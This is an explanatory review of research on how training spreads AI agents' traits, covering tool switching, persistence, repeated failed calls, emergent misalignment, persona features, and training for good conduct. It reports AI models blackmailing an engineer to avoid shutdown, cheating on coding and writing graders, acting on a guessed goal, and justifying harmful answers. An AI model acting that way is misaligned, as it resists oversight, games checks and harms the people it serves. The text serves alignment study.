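These models already switched often enough for RL to reward it. To make switching rarer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games played by a second scripted player, which kept using the familiar tool until that tool had failed four times. Depending on the mixture, between one in 23 and one in 23,000 of the decisions the models saw after two failures were switches. The researchers then ran RL 210 times and tested each resulting model on nine rules.

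The model learned to switch on none of the nine rules in 138 runs, on all of them in 53, and on some of them in only 19. All 90 runs failed when switches made up at most one in 232 decisions in the training games. RL then made the models more stubborn, reducing the already small probability they gave to switching by between a quarter and a half.

A group of attempts can teach the model to switch only if at least one of them switches and wins. The researchers could estimate before training how many such groups a run would contain. If q is the chance that one attempt at a problem switches in time and wins, N is the number of attempts in a group, and the problem comes up r times, the expected number is

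Σ r × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

summed over all the problems. A run with about 35 expected successful groups had even odds of learning to switch. With about 10, the chance was one in ten, and with about 80 it was nine in ten.

This count explains why larger groups did worse with the same total of 102,400 attempts. In one comparison, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of four, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. With groups of 256, the attempts cover just 400 problems, and if 5% of rules have changed, only about 20 of those problems reward switching. Those 20 problems cannot supply 35 successful groups, however many attempts each one gets. All 10 runs learned to switch when trained on the same 400 problems eight times each.

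More training also worked in some cases that had looked hopeless. At the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch when given four or eight times as many attempts, almost exactly as the count predicted. Restarting from the original model lost the progress already made. One uninterrupted run succeeded in 9 of 10 cases, but eight fresh starts sharing the same budget produced a success in only 3 of 10.

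In one run, the model never tried the unfamiliar tool on one of the nine rules during RL, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. This could happen if RL strengthened a general procedure, such as "after the familiar tool fails, try the other one". The original model had learned about switching from 39 rules with the same structure: an obstacle, its familiar tool, and a second tool that normally belongs to another obstacle. A successful switch on a chest may therefore strengthen the mechanism that also controls switching on a wall of ice. That would also explain why most runs learned all the rules or none, although Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues have not examined the models' internals to check.

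This is good evidence that RL can spread a tendency to cases it never rewarded directly. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, the element the rules share is abstract. But the rules are also nearly identical in form, and nobody has tested whether the tendency would carry over to a game with five tools or to a different kind of task. The models had at most 85 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The figure of 35 also depends on the training method, since runs with lower learning rates needed two to three times as many successful groups.

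The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text, on single decisions from the game. After one failure, it switched 95% of the time when it only weakly associated the obstacle with the familiar tool, and 74% of the time when the association was strong. The researchers could not yet test RL on it because it won only 60% of complete games under the normal rules, mostly because it wrote invalid actions.

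Larger models differ widely in how readily they switch goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measured bias towards the current goal, which averaged 4.55 for GPT-5, 3.17 for people and 2.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed goals in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. These models differ in too many ways to tell from these scores what kind of training made one more stubborn than another.

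### Training models to keep searching

An agent that stops too soon never reaches the successes that RL could reinforce. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in models that answer questions about small details in large images, such as a number on a shipping container, and can zoom in on one region at a time. Another model classified the failures of two such models, and attributed 75.1% of one's failures and 85.4% of the other's to giving up or answering too early. Ordinary RL did not fix this. For one of the two, Qwen3-VL-8B, it raised accuracy on the hardest images from 42.5% to 53.8% within ten training steps, but accuracy had slipped to 50.0% by step 200.

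The Persistent Exploration method makes the model try again when it gives a wrong answer in training. The software deletes the answer and the reasoning just before it, but keeps the record of earlier zooms. It then starts the model's next turn with a few sentences about needing to inspect a different region, and forces it to zoom again. This repeats until the model is right or runs out of turns. Between 18% and 29% of failed first attempts eventually succeeded. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of groups in which every attempt failed fell from 38% to 23%, so the model had more to learn from. The training also penalises the early wrong answers and teaches the model to judge whether to accept an answer or try again.

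Accuracy on the hardest images rose to 66.0%. A method that gave hard problems extra attempts from scratch reached 59.4%, so it seems to help if the model can see where it has already looked. Forcing the ordinary RL model to use all its turns at test time gave only 52.8%, so having to continue was not enough by itself.

The extra search seems to matter more than any general improvement in reading images. Across images of all difficulties, the new model beat ordinary RL by 1.9 points when both could zoom only twice, and by 7.6 points when they could zoom ten times. But part of the persistence comes from the software even after training, because whenever the model judges that an answer needs another try, the software removes the answer and forces another zoom.

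The researchers also had a model label what happened in each test run. The table shows the percentage of runs that contained each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Persistent Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping too early | 29.2 | 23.8 | 9.7 |
| Recovering with a changed strategy | 2.5 | 5.1 | 49.1 |
| Repeating a failed action | 3.7 | 1.6 | 45.2 |
| Returning to a region without learning anything | 5.1 | 1.9 | 63.2 |

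The training greatly increased useful changes of strategy, but it increased pointless repetition almost as much. The figures exaggerate how much more likely each behaviour became at any given step, because longer runs give the model more chances to do both and the labels record only whether a behaviour occurs at least once. Even so, the model had not learned to be very selective about when and how to continue.

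Sarch and colleagues tested the tendency only in visual search. The model did better than one trained with ordinary RL on three other benchmarks, including one with maps and charts, where accuracy rose from 46.4% to 53.6%. But all three involve finding details in large images with the same zoom tool. It is unknown whether the model would also keep trying longer when a program fails or a web search finds nothing, and the researchers leave other domains to future work.

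### Too little persistence and too much

Imitation can change persistence as well. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 59,000 records of a stronger model working in a computer terminal. They made four versions, cutting off the records after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Short records rarely include the stronger model's recoveries late in a long task, after early attempts have failed. Each version made eight attempts at every task in a terminal benchmark.

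| Length of training records (tokens) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Successful attempts that included an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Hours of training | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |

The 4,000-token model often failed to follow up on a problem. In a web-scraper task, it never recovered after seeing the main bug. It dismissed the faulty output as acceptable, edited the final report instead of the corrupted data, or used its remaining steps on an unrelated error. The 16,000-token model solved this task five times, and in four of those it hit the bug and then repaired it, once after 22 rounds of work. In another task, modernising an old Fortran program, the build has to fail before the agent can fix it. Successes on that task rose from 2 of 8 with the shortest records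 to 7 of 8 with the longest.

Going from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens did not increase the number of successes, but the average successful run grew from 10.8 rounds to 12.7. In many of its failed attempts at the scraper, the 16,000-token model wrote a working script, then noticed a minor formatting flaw and either corrected it repeatedly or broke the script trying to fix it. Dang and colleagues call this over-persistence.

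The evidence for over-persistence is weaker than the evidence for giving up too early. The paper's two main examples are the scraper task, which the 8,000-token model solved 8 times, and a text-editor task, which it solved 5 times. But the 12,000-token model, which the paper presents as the best balanced, solved them only 3 times and once, fewer than the 16,000-token model's 5 and 3. Differences of one or two successes in eight attempts could also be chance. Longer records also meant up to five times as much training, so the amount of training changed along with its content.

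Dang and colleagues also tried training in two stages, first on 8,000-token records and then on selected longer ones. Successes at 16,000 tokens rose from 110 to 126 when they kept the 75% of continuations that were most predictable under the first-stage model, to 122 when they kept a random 75%, and to 123 when they used all the eligible records. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding a second stage, and little from the selection.

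An agent may also keep going because its software prompts it to. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) sends agents back to work up to six times when they stop before finishing, to see whether this pressure leads them to break rules.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Small language models can become more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail, even though the error message should discourage them. When an agent's call fails, the software usually adds the call and the error message to the text that the model reads next. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four possible actions, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the model had seen it fail. If the models always wrote the most probable next token, they would reproduce the failed call exactly in 19% of cases,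 compared with none before the attempt. The rate was 43% for the smallest model and zero for two of the others.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Call recorded." The models were still much more likely to write the call again. Having the call in the text accounted for 83% of the effect, so failing to understand the error was not the main cause. Neither adding a hint about the correct call to the error message nor instructing the models not to repeat failed calls measurably changed the probability of repetition. Quoting the failed call a second time made repetition more likely.

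Gumaan then let one 0.5-billion-parameter model work freely on 24 office tasks under different ways of handling failures. The table shows how many of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failed action, and how many tasks it solved.

| What the software does after a failure | Repeated failures | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
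| Describes the failure without quoting the call | 16% | 33% |
| Shows both but blocks the exact call | 8% | 42% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failure caused by far the most repetition. It returned the model to exactly the text that had produced the mistake, and because this model always chose the most probable action, it made the same mistake again. A model that chose its words with some randomness would repeat the mistake less often.

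Blocking the exact call nearly ended repetition but did not help the model solve more tasks. In one run, the model had written the same bad call five times in a row. When the software blocked that call, the model made the same basic mistake again and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Instructing the model not to repeat itself did seem to raise the number of tasks solved, although it did not reliably reduce repetition. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for this.

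Rewording the record of the failure removed about three-quarters of the effect without any training. This suggests that the models don't have a general tendency to keep trying, so a simple count of retries would make them look more persistent than they are. The effect was smaller in the larger models within each family, and Gumaan did not test any above 1.7 billion parameters. Loops also occur for other reasons. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports that a model solving a mechanical puzzle succeeded less often in conditions where it looped more (a correlation of −0.69). One suggested reason for the looping is that a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the model gets no new input that might prompt a different move.

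### Continuing with the wrong task

An agent can complete a sequence of actions well without checking that the sequence still serves its task. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of household, science and shopping tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They left the history and current situation unchanged and told the models they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still took an action in 81.3% of its responses on household tasks, 36.7% on science tasks and 94.6% on shopping tasks.

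The agent was much more likely to act when the situation suggested an obvious next step. If it was holding an object in the household environment and had just arrived at a cupboard, for example, it could open the cupboard or put the object inside. In such situations it acted 99.7% of the time. When it still had to choose an object or a destination, it acted only 28.9% of the time and otherwise asked about the task. Some of these actions were harmless, such as looking around, but others committed the agent to a choice. In one shopping task, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the goal, inferred from its own earlier click that the buyer wanted grey curtains, and bought them.

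To see how training affects this, Liu and colleagues changed the task so that the next action in the original record was wrong. For example, they might change the task from buying a blue shirt to buying a red one, keep the page the same, and check whether the model still selected blue. They tested seven models before and after 800 steps of supervised fine-tuning in each environment. The table shows how often three of them took the old action.

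| Model | Household, before | Household, after | Science, before | Science, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 14.3% | 0.6% | 6.6% | 7.4% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 42.9% | 0.0% | 16.3% | 0.1% | 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% | 55.0% | 2.2% | 33.1% | 4.9% | 22.9% |

The old action became more common in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. In ordinary training records, the history always fits the stated task. As in CoinRun, a policy that reads the task and one that continues the pattern in the history therefore score equally well in training. During fine-tuning, the models' attention shifted away from the words of the task and toward the current situation, which fits this explanation.

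The old action also became more common when Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all three environments together. Training it on examples that restated the task before each action did not solve the problem either. In one test, the model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Ordinary RL also made the old action more likely, though they tried it only on Qwen3-4B.

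In these tests, the new task appears in the prompt as if it had been there from the start, alongside a history that fits the old task. This is not quite the same as a user changing their mind halfway through. A model might respond better if it saw an explicit message cancelling the old task.

Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to take the task into account. For each training example, they swapped in a similar but different task and measured how much less likely the recorded response became. They penalised the model if this difference shrank below its level at the start of training. Qwen3-8B took the old action less often, and its average success rate on kinds of task absent from training rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. Swapping in random tasks helped little or not at all, perhaps because the recorded response was already so unlikely under an unrelated task that the comparison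 taught the model nothing.

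## How trained traits of conduct spread across domains

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad conduct after training on bad conduct in one narrow domain. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions they had selected, and in 6% of answers to a set of 48 they had fixed in advance. When they trained a model on the same code presented as teaching material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The code alone therefore could not explain the change, which seemed to depend on the intention that the examples implied.

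The control may not work for every model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

Still, advice about crime has much less in common with insecure code than one maze has with another, so a spread from one to the other looks more like a change in general disposition than most of the results on exploration and persistence do. Researchers often describe such a change as a new persona, a pattern of behaviour that fits a short description such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic" (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

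### A line between two domains

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such traits spread. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe answers about either medicine or extreme sports. They then asked the models about other subjects, such as cooking, cybersecurity and do-it-yourself repairs, and had another model judge which answers were unsafe. They repeated this with many training settings, so that some models barely picked up the trait and others showed it nearly all the time.

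The researchers then applied a probit transform, which converts a rate to a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. After this conversion, the rates in any two domains fell close to a straight line:

z_out = α + β × z_in

Here z_in is the converted rate in the training domain, z_out is the converted rate in the other domain, and α and β are the line's intercept and slope. For medicine and DIY, a single line fitted to all five models accounted for 97% of the variation in the converted rates. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues found similar lines relating the accuracy of image classifiers and other systems on familiar data to their accuracy on unfamiliar data.

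Suppose that when a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions, it also gives them to 20% of DIY questions. The table shows how the DIY rate would change with the medical rate at two slopes.

| Unsafe answers in medicine | DIY, slope 0.63 | DIY, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 7% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 84% | 42% | 32% |
| 98% | 66% | 46% |

When the medical rate is 50%, both lines put the DIY rate at 20%, which is 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. Raising the medical rate to 84% moves it up one standard deviation. A slope of 0.63 then raises the DIY rate to 42% (−0.21), and a slope of 0.37 raises it to 32% (−0.47). With the shallower slope, the trait spreads less once the model has learned it well, but more when the medical rate is below 50%. Real lines can also differ in their intercepts, so the slope alone does not determine how much a trait spreads.

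A simple threshold model would produce such lines. Suppose training must push the model a certain amount before it answers a given question unsafely, and that these thresholds follow a normal distribution in each domain. The unsafe rate is then the share of thresholds that the push exceeds. If a fixed fraction of the push on medical questions also acts on DIY questions, the converted rates lie on a line, and a larger fraction makes it steeper. Longer training moves the model along the line, but the slope changes only if the fraction does. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test this threshold model, but it fits what they found when they varied the training.

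### What changes the slope

Most of the usual training choices hardly changed the slope. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it varied by at most 0.13 when the researchers changed the penalty on large weights or trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. These choices reduced the spread of unsafe answers mainly by making the model learn less in the training domain. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that broad misalignment generally rose as the model fitted its narrow training data better. They tried several schedules for changing the learning rate, but none let a model learn the data equally well with much less misalignment.

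The choice of layers mattered more. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three of them at a time. For medicine and DIY, training the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for the last three. Training the last three gave the shallower slope in all ten pairs of domains when the researchers combined results across models, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models.

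A shallower slope matters only if it means less spread at the same level of learning. The researchers therefore matched runs whose in-domain rates differed by no more than two percentage points. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 1.95 points. The benefit appears mainly when a model has learned the trait well. When both runs gave unsafe answers to at least half of the in-domain questions, the median reduction was 28 points.

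The same effect appeared when one of the models learned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Its accuracy on other kinds of text and in other languages followed in-domain accuracy more closely when training changed earlier layers. Reading comprehension is a skill, so the effect of depth does not seem to be limited to dispositions. The reason for the effect is unclear. When the researchers added an "unsafe" pattern to the network's activity instead of changing its weights, the pattern had the most effect in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

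For sycophancy, by contrast, the line was close to z_out = z_in whether the researchers trained early or late layers, so a model that flattered users in 84% of its legal answers would also do so in about 84% of its financial ones. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily. But in the legal and medical examples they print, a named user states a mistaken belief and the assistant agrees. If the questions in other domains follow the same pattern, the models may have learned a habit tied to that cue, which would occur in every domain without being a general disposition.

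To test whether the lines could predict a new model's behaviour, the researchers fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% in unsafe answers. For unsafe answers, 7 of 50 tests gave worse results than using the new model's average rate for every prediction. OLMo-3-7B accounts for some of the worst errors. When it trained on extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits.

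That is accurate enough for a rough warning, but a developer must first measure the line for each pair of domains. The rates also depend on the judge. The main judge labelled 25.4% of the medical and DIY answers unsafe, while a judge using Betley and colleagues' stricter criteria labelled 4.3% of the same answers misaligned. The lines still appeared with the stricter criteria, but rates from different studies are not comparable.

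### A persona already in the model

A common explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model has learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of speaker, including reckless and malicious ones. Narrow training on bad answers then strengthens one of these personas, which affects the model's answers on every subject.

Nadaf looked for such a persona in the Qwen model before any bad training. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, first after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after one describing the same speaker as cautious, so any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. In each of four domains, Nadaf found the four main directions of this difference, out of 5,120 dimensions. The sets of directions from different domains had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where identical sets score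 1 and random sets score about 0.0008.

Nadaf then removed these persona directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. None of the resulting model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the intervention and 27.5% when an equal number of random directions were removed. Nadaf also added the persona directions to the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice. As their strength increased, the misalignment rate rose from zero to 45.4%, while nearly all the answers stayed coherent. Adding random directions of the same strength had no effect.

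These interventions show that something already in the model can produce broad misalignment. They are weaker evidence of why a narrow lesson spreads, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the lesson. The model's score for reproducing the bad behaviour in the training domain fell from 0.902 to zero. In Mukherjee and colleagues' terms, the intervention may only have moved the model to the bottom of its line. Nadaf also notes that both scores come from the same judgement of how well aligned an answer is, so an intervention that improves all answers would lower both.

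Removing the persona directions as the model wrote its answers, after its bad training had finished, eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Preventing the weights from changing along those directions during training had no effect, with misalignment rates of 26.6% and 26.7%. The directions therefore seem to matter more while the conduct is forming than afterwards, although removing them at the end may just be a weaker intervention.

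In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in four other models. They used a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, each responding to a particular kind of text. In one model, a feature responded to attempts to talk a chatbot into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Strengthening this feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening random features had almost no effect.

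In another model, however, different features produced different harmful personas. One led to declarations of grandeur, a second to rigid rules about how men and women should behave, and a third to calls for mass mobilisation. The term "persona" may therefore cover several tendencies that training can strengthen separately.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model wrote from the same content did. Either the question-and-answer format or the model's wording could explain the difference.

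An experiment by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues suggests that training on answers written by people, rather than by a model, can also cause broad misalignment. They used answers from a chemistry forum for fine-tuning, and both the most and the least popular answers caused some broad misalignment, although the least popular caused more. Popular chemistry answers have no obvious connection with a malicious persona. The researchers consider another possible contributor, which is the model losing the effects of its earlier safety training.

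### Similarity to the training questions

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a rival account, in which bad conduct spreads to questions that the model represents much like its training questions. They gathered 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity for each question and measured its distance from the average activity for the training questions. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for harmfulness.

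The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures probably overstate how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported results from the layer with the strongest correlation for each model. In the experiments by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, activity before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between individual questions.

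The form of the training data affected misalignment even when the content stayed the same. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, for example by turning a question about blood donation into a programming task, and rewrote insecure code as advice. On average, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. The test questions were ordinary conversation, so the advice versions resembled them more closely.

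Their results are also evidence against a single "misalignment direction" that all bad training strengthens. Models trained on bad medical and financial advice changed in similar directions, but a model trained on insecure code changed in a nearly unrelated one. In one test, a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.28%. Nadaf found that three separately trained models changed in very similar directions, but all three were trained on advice, so the similarity may come partly from the shared format.

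Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil. The instructed models gave more harmful answers on average, but their harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance. Averaged over four models, the correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. So a fine-tuned model does not behave as if it had taken on an evil role for every question.

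This does not rule out a persona that fine-tuning attaches to some questions more strongly than others. Similarity could determine which questions bring out the bad conduct, and the persona could determine what kind of conduct appears. Similarity alone doesn't explain why adding a persona direction misaligns a model that has had no bad training, and a general persona doesn't explain why some questions are affected much more than others. The combined account would also fit Thorndike and Woodworth's idea that practice spreads through shared elements, provided that similarity depends on how the model represents the questions, not on how people see them.

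### Rewarding good conduct

If the effects of training on bad conduct can spread, the effects of training on good conduct might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They had a language model write realistic conversations in 12 domains, such as health, law and business. Each conversation was designed to call for one of 15 traits, including honesty, caution about irreversible harm, and openness to correction. A conversation about medication might require helping someone safely stop taking it without claiming more certainty than the evidence allows.

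They then used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and rewarded answers that showed the intended trait. A control model trained for the same amount on standard data only. For a second model, the 5% contained only health conversations, and the researchers tested it on evaluations outside health. The table compares both models with the control.

| Conversations used for the 5% | Evaluations improved | Statistically significant gains | Significant losses | Average gain, in percentage points |
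|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 44 of 53 | 30 | 3 | 9.1 |
| Health only | 17 of 19 | 14 | 1 | 11.3 |

The stronger evidence of transfer comes from a model whose added training contained only conversations about health. On impossible coding tasks, which models could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another model, whose added conversations left out health and science, still improved on health evaluations.

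Rewarding the traits seems to have caused the improvement. When the researchers kept the conversations from all domains but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven of them. The trait-trained model's refusals also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% of answers on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only questions that neither model had refused.

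The trained model also became better at science questions and programming, so greater ability may explain some of its gains on evaluations that require accurate answers. The error estimates cover variation between answers but not between training runs. The researchers also considered whether the model had learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the model improved on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real user conversations, though the average gain on these evaluations was only 3.6 points.

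The training does not seem to have strengthened a single disposition to behave well. If one disposition controlled all these evaluations, a model that did well on one would usually do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average correlation between evaluations of only 0.107. This is more than chance would produce, but knowing a model's rank on one evaluation helps very little in predicting its rank on another. The single pattern that best summarised the differences between the models accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% for shuffled data.

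The weak correlation and the broad improvement are compatible, because the training may have strengthened many separate tendencies at once. Similarly, moving a class to a better school could raise marks in every subject, even if the pupils who are best at French are seldom the best at mathematics. The training rewarded 15 traits, and a good answer to a difficult health question may call for several of them. Noisy evaluations would also make the correlations look weaker than they are. The results therefore support broad transfer of good conduct, but they do not show that good conduct is a single trait.

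Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the good conduct would persist after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They fine-tuned both the trained model and a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. On a general test of misalignment, the trained model's score fell by 0.08 and the other's by 0.36. The effects of the bad advice spread much less in the trained model, although its medical answers still got considerably worse. This comparison cannot show that the beneficial traits were responsible, because any large amount of reinforcement learning might have the same effect.

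A fairer comparison used prompts that told the models to give bad medical guidance. These prompts lowered the average score from 0.395 to 0.144 in the control model and from 0.455 to 0.336 in the model trained on beneficial traits. Both models improved by similar amounts when a prompt told them to be careful and helpful, so the training had not simply made the model less responsive to prompts.

### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

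In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic compared ways of teaching good conduct. They tested models in fictional scenarios that tempted the models to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests. The table shows how often it misbehaved after further fine-tuning on different examples, and how many tokens of training text were used.

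| Fine-tuning examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| An AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists and reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set of examples closely resembled the tests and always showed the right behaviour, but training on it had little effect. Examples that also gave ethical reasons for the behaviour worked much better. The advice examples were the least like the tests, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. Training on them achieved the same result with far less text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader, automated assessment of its conduct.

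The result depended on the quality of the advice. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the model trained on the advice misbehaved in 19% of the tests. Because the examples that worked differed from the others in more than their subject, the comparison does not show that distant examples generally transfer better than close ones.

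Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. In one comparison, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. They suspect that Claude had partly reverted to what it learned from its original training text about AI characters, who often behave badly in science fiction. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

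Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some alignment training generalises poorly. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail tests, the model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations very different from those in training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Their positive results show that training on carefully chosen examples can generalise further, but don't show that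 alignment training usually does. These results also come mainly from small and medium-sized Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at larger scales.

### What survives later training

A trait that spreads widely may not last if developers later train the model for something else. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made its conduct worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but that this effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason through problems. In more realistic conversations and tasks, it made little difference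 whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs.

Earlier documents can still affect what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good conduct. As with the coin at the end of every level, the examples fitted more than one rule, so models fine-tuned on identical examples could come to follow different values depending on the earlier documents.

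Character training gives much less protection when later training rewards misconduct directly. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter model that was taught a constitution that included honesty and avoiding harm. The model was then rewarded for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through this training, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model without the character training. By the end, the two models were about equally harmful. The character-trained model had also learned to justify breaking its rules, such as by reasoning that a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". Such arguments came before 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the other model.

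Giving reasons for the rules made little difference here, in apparent contrast to *Teaching Claude Why*. But the only substantial reason Khursheed and colleagues tested was that following the rules would serve American interests, which is very different from the ethical reasoning in Anthropic's examples.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. The character-trained models learned to cheat on similar tasks, but they still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note that a grader would score by counting grateful phrases. They had also cheated less on these writing tasks before the programming training, so some of the effect of character training survived it.

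## Does training on hard tasks produce a general drive to succeed?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that training AI systems to solve hard problems also makes them driven. Their larger argument, that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone, relies partly on this claim, but the claim can be judged separately. If they are right, practice at overcoming obstacles in some tasks should make a system harder to stop in others.

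### The argument in four premises

In the book's online supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they ask whether an AI could cure various diseases without a strong tendency to persist. For Alzheimer's they think it possibly could, if simple drug discoveries are enough. For ageing, they think the AI would have to be dogged and strategic. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

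1. Hard tasks need an agent that keeps going when it meets obstacles.
2. Training strengthens whatever tendencies raise the chance of success, so training on hard tasks strengthens this one.
3. A network can learn one general tendency to get past obstacles more easily than many local ones.
4. The general tendency then also operates where nobody trained it or wants it.

The third premise is mostly implicit, but the fourth doesn't follow from the second without it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the "driven" behaviour "comes automatically", without any developer intending it.

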